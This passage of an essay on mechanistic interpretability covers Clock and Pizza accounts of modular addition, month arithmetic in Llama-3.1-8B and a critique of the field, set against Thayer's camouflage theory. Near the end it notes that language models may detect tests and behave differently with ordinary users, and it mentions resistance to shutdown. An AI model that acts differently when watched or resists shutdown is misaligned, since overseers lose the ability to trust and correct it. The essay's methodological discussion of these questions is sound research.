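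Other researchers had tried to give a general account by extending the Clock to a wider family of mathematical tasks, including reordering lists. That attempt failed because a later study found that networks trained on reordering used a different method. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that their own account covers both tasks and everything in between, but they have not tested the intermediate tasks.

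*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) went further that December, arguing that the Clock as originally described does not arise in practice. A Clock network should place every pair of numbers on the rim of a circle. In the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, however, the first layer of neurons after attention showed the same filled disc as in a Pizza network. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity. This is good evidence that the first layers are alike, but Zhong and colleagues' example networks still differed in how much their final scores depended on the gap between the two numbers.

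Researchers have not settled on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends the work to multiplication, cites both the Clock and Pizza as separate solutions and the account that unifies them. In October 2026, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* still described Nanda's network as using the Clock.

The results so far mostly support Gould's point, since the account that covers the most networks is the more abstract one. But like natural selection, the abstract account doesn't predict specific details, such as that a network with one circle will fail on opposite numbers. The Pizza algorithm does predict this, so someone who wants to know which sums a particular network will get wrong needs the more specific account.

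Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, adds months by computing the ordinary sum and then turning it back into a month, rather than adding on a circle of twelve as the small networks suggest it should. Feucht and colleagues found that it often goes wrong in the second step. When it gave the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October", they could still recover the correct sum, 30, in 63% of their interventions. They also found that the model was surprisingly bad at explicit modular arithmetic with 7, 12 or 24.

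The specific prediction therefore failed, but the more abstract idea may still hold. Llama combines circles of 2, 5 and 10. For example, a number that is even and leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 must end in 4. McCracken and colleagues tested only small networks, so it is still a hypothesis that their idea applies to Llama.

### Can mechanisms explain a large model at all?

Some researchers doubt that accumulating results like these will ever explain a commercial chatbot. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that large models are complex systems in which vast numbers of parts interact weakly, like the weather, which meteorologists study without tracing every molecule. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind fills about a kilobyte, roughly a billion times less.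 The essay suggests that if such a short description were adequate, developers could have built a much smaller model.

In Kitcher's example of the births, one sentence explains the ratio of boys to girls without reproducing the history of every pregnancy. A short explanation of one behaviour need not describe the whole network either. But the sentence can't predict the sex of any particular child. AI Frontiers similarly argues that short explanations leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers lie. That loss matters less to someone who wants to know how a model usually adds than to someone who has to rule out even one catastrophic reply.

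The essay also argues from the field's record. It cites a study of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, in which researchers spent months finding the parts responsible for one task, but those parts did worse when the format changed slightly. In another test it cites, sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. The essay concludes that returns from such research have been "roughly nonexistent".

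That verdict now looks too harsh. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for several kinds of question that differ in much more than format. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites this result as evidence that researchers can, in principle, uncover general circuits. But the model is small by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues found compact groups of neurons for only about a tenth of their prompts. Both sides could be right about different parts of the same model, as in other disputes about relative significance.

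AI Frontiers recommends starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach that its author has helped develop. This may be more useful for controlling models, but it needs the same tests. The persona features were patterns of this kind, and only a fifth of those that Vetter and colleagues chose caused any misalignment. "Complex systems resist mechanistic explanation" is also a very broad claim. Its supporters should say in advance what share of a large model's behaviour would have to be explained before they would give it up.

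### Where the two fields differ

The comparison is weakened because Thayer's main claim was about function, while most claims about networks are about mechanism. To show that pink protects flamingos, Thayer needed to know what had killed them over many generations, and he did not. A researcher who says that 28 neurons do addition can switch them off and check whether the network still adds correctly. Thayer's claim about mechanism, that graded colour cancels shading, has held up well, so the failure of his main claim is a poor reason to expect claims about mechanism in networks to fail. Researchers in both fields still have to ask how many cases a real mechanism covers.

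Researchers can also copy, alter and retrain networks, which strengthens the case for demanding tests. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could train hundreds of networks from different random starting points and count how often each internal structure appeared. Biologists cannot rerun the evolution of stripes in the horse family, which happened once. But fast experiments also make it easier to search until something fits. A researcher can try a thousand features in less time than Thayer spent finding a background for one bird. Retraining a large commercial model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so retraining is most useful for smaller networks, which people have less need to understand.

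Biologists could take 120 years to test what a deer's shading does because the coat has barely changed since 1896, but a chatbot may be out of date before anyone has repeated an experiment on it. This strengthens the case for recording the date and scope of every claim, including the model version. It also weakens the case for measuring coverage across many models, because the result describes a population that will soon be replaced. Beatty's doubt about whether such proportions are worth knowing is therefore more serious for AI models than for animals.

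Unlike the paper moths used in field experiments, language models may also detect that they are being tested. A model that behaves well in an obvious test might behave differently with ordinary users. This weakens the comparison with field experiments, at least for claims about behaviour such as resistance to shutdown. An addition circuit is less likely to depend on whether the model treats a sum as a test. Either side of a dispute can also explain away an awkward result by saying that the model detected the test. Like Thayer's critical moment, that explanation needs independent evidence, such as a difference in behaviour between realistic and obviously artificial versions of the same task.

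Finally, Thayer's theory is a selected example, remembered because it failed so absurdly. Gould recalls that teachers routinely used the flamingo theory to illustrate bad reasoning and dismissed it in a sentence. His other examples of fixed ideas, such as a naturalist's belief that all rocks were made of tiny single-celled organisms, have the same bias. Newton and Darwin are selected too, for their success. Nobody has counted how many broad theories fail, so we can't use Thayer's case to estimate how likely the next one is to be wrong.

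This weakens any argument that bases a prediction about AI research on Thayer's failure. The reasons for naming a background before looking for a match still hold, because they don't depend on Thayer having been wrong about flamingos.
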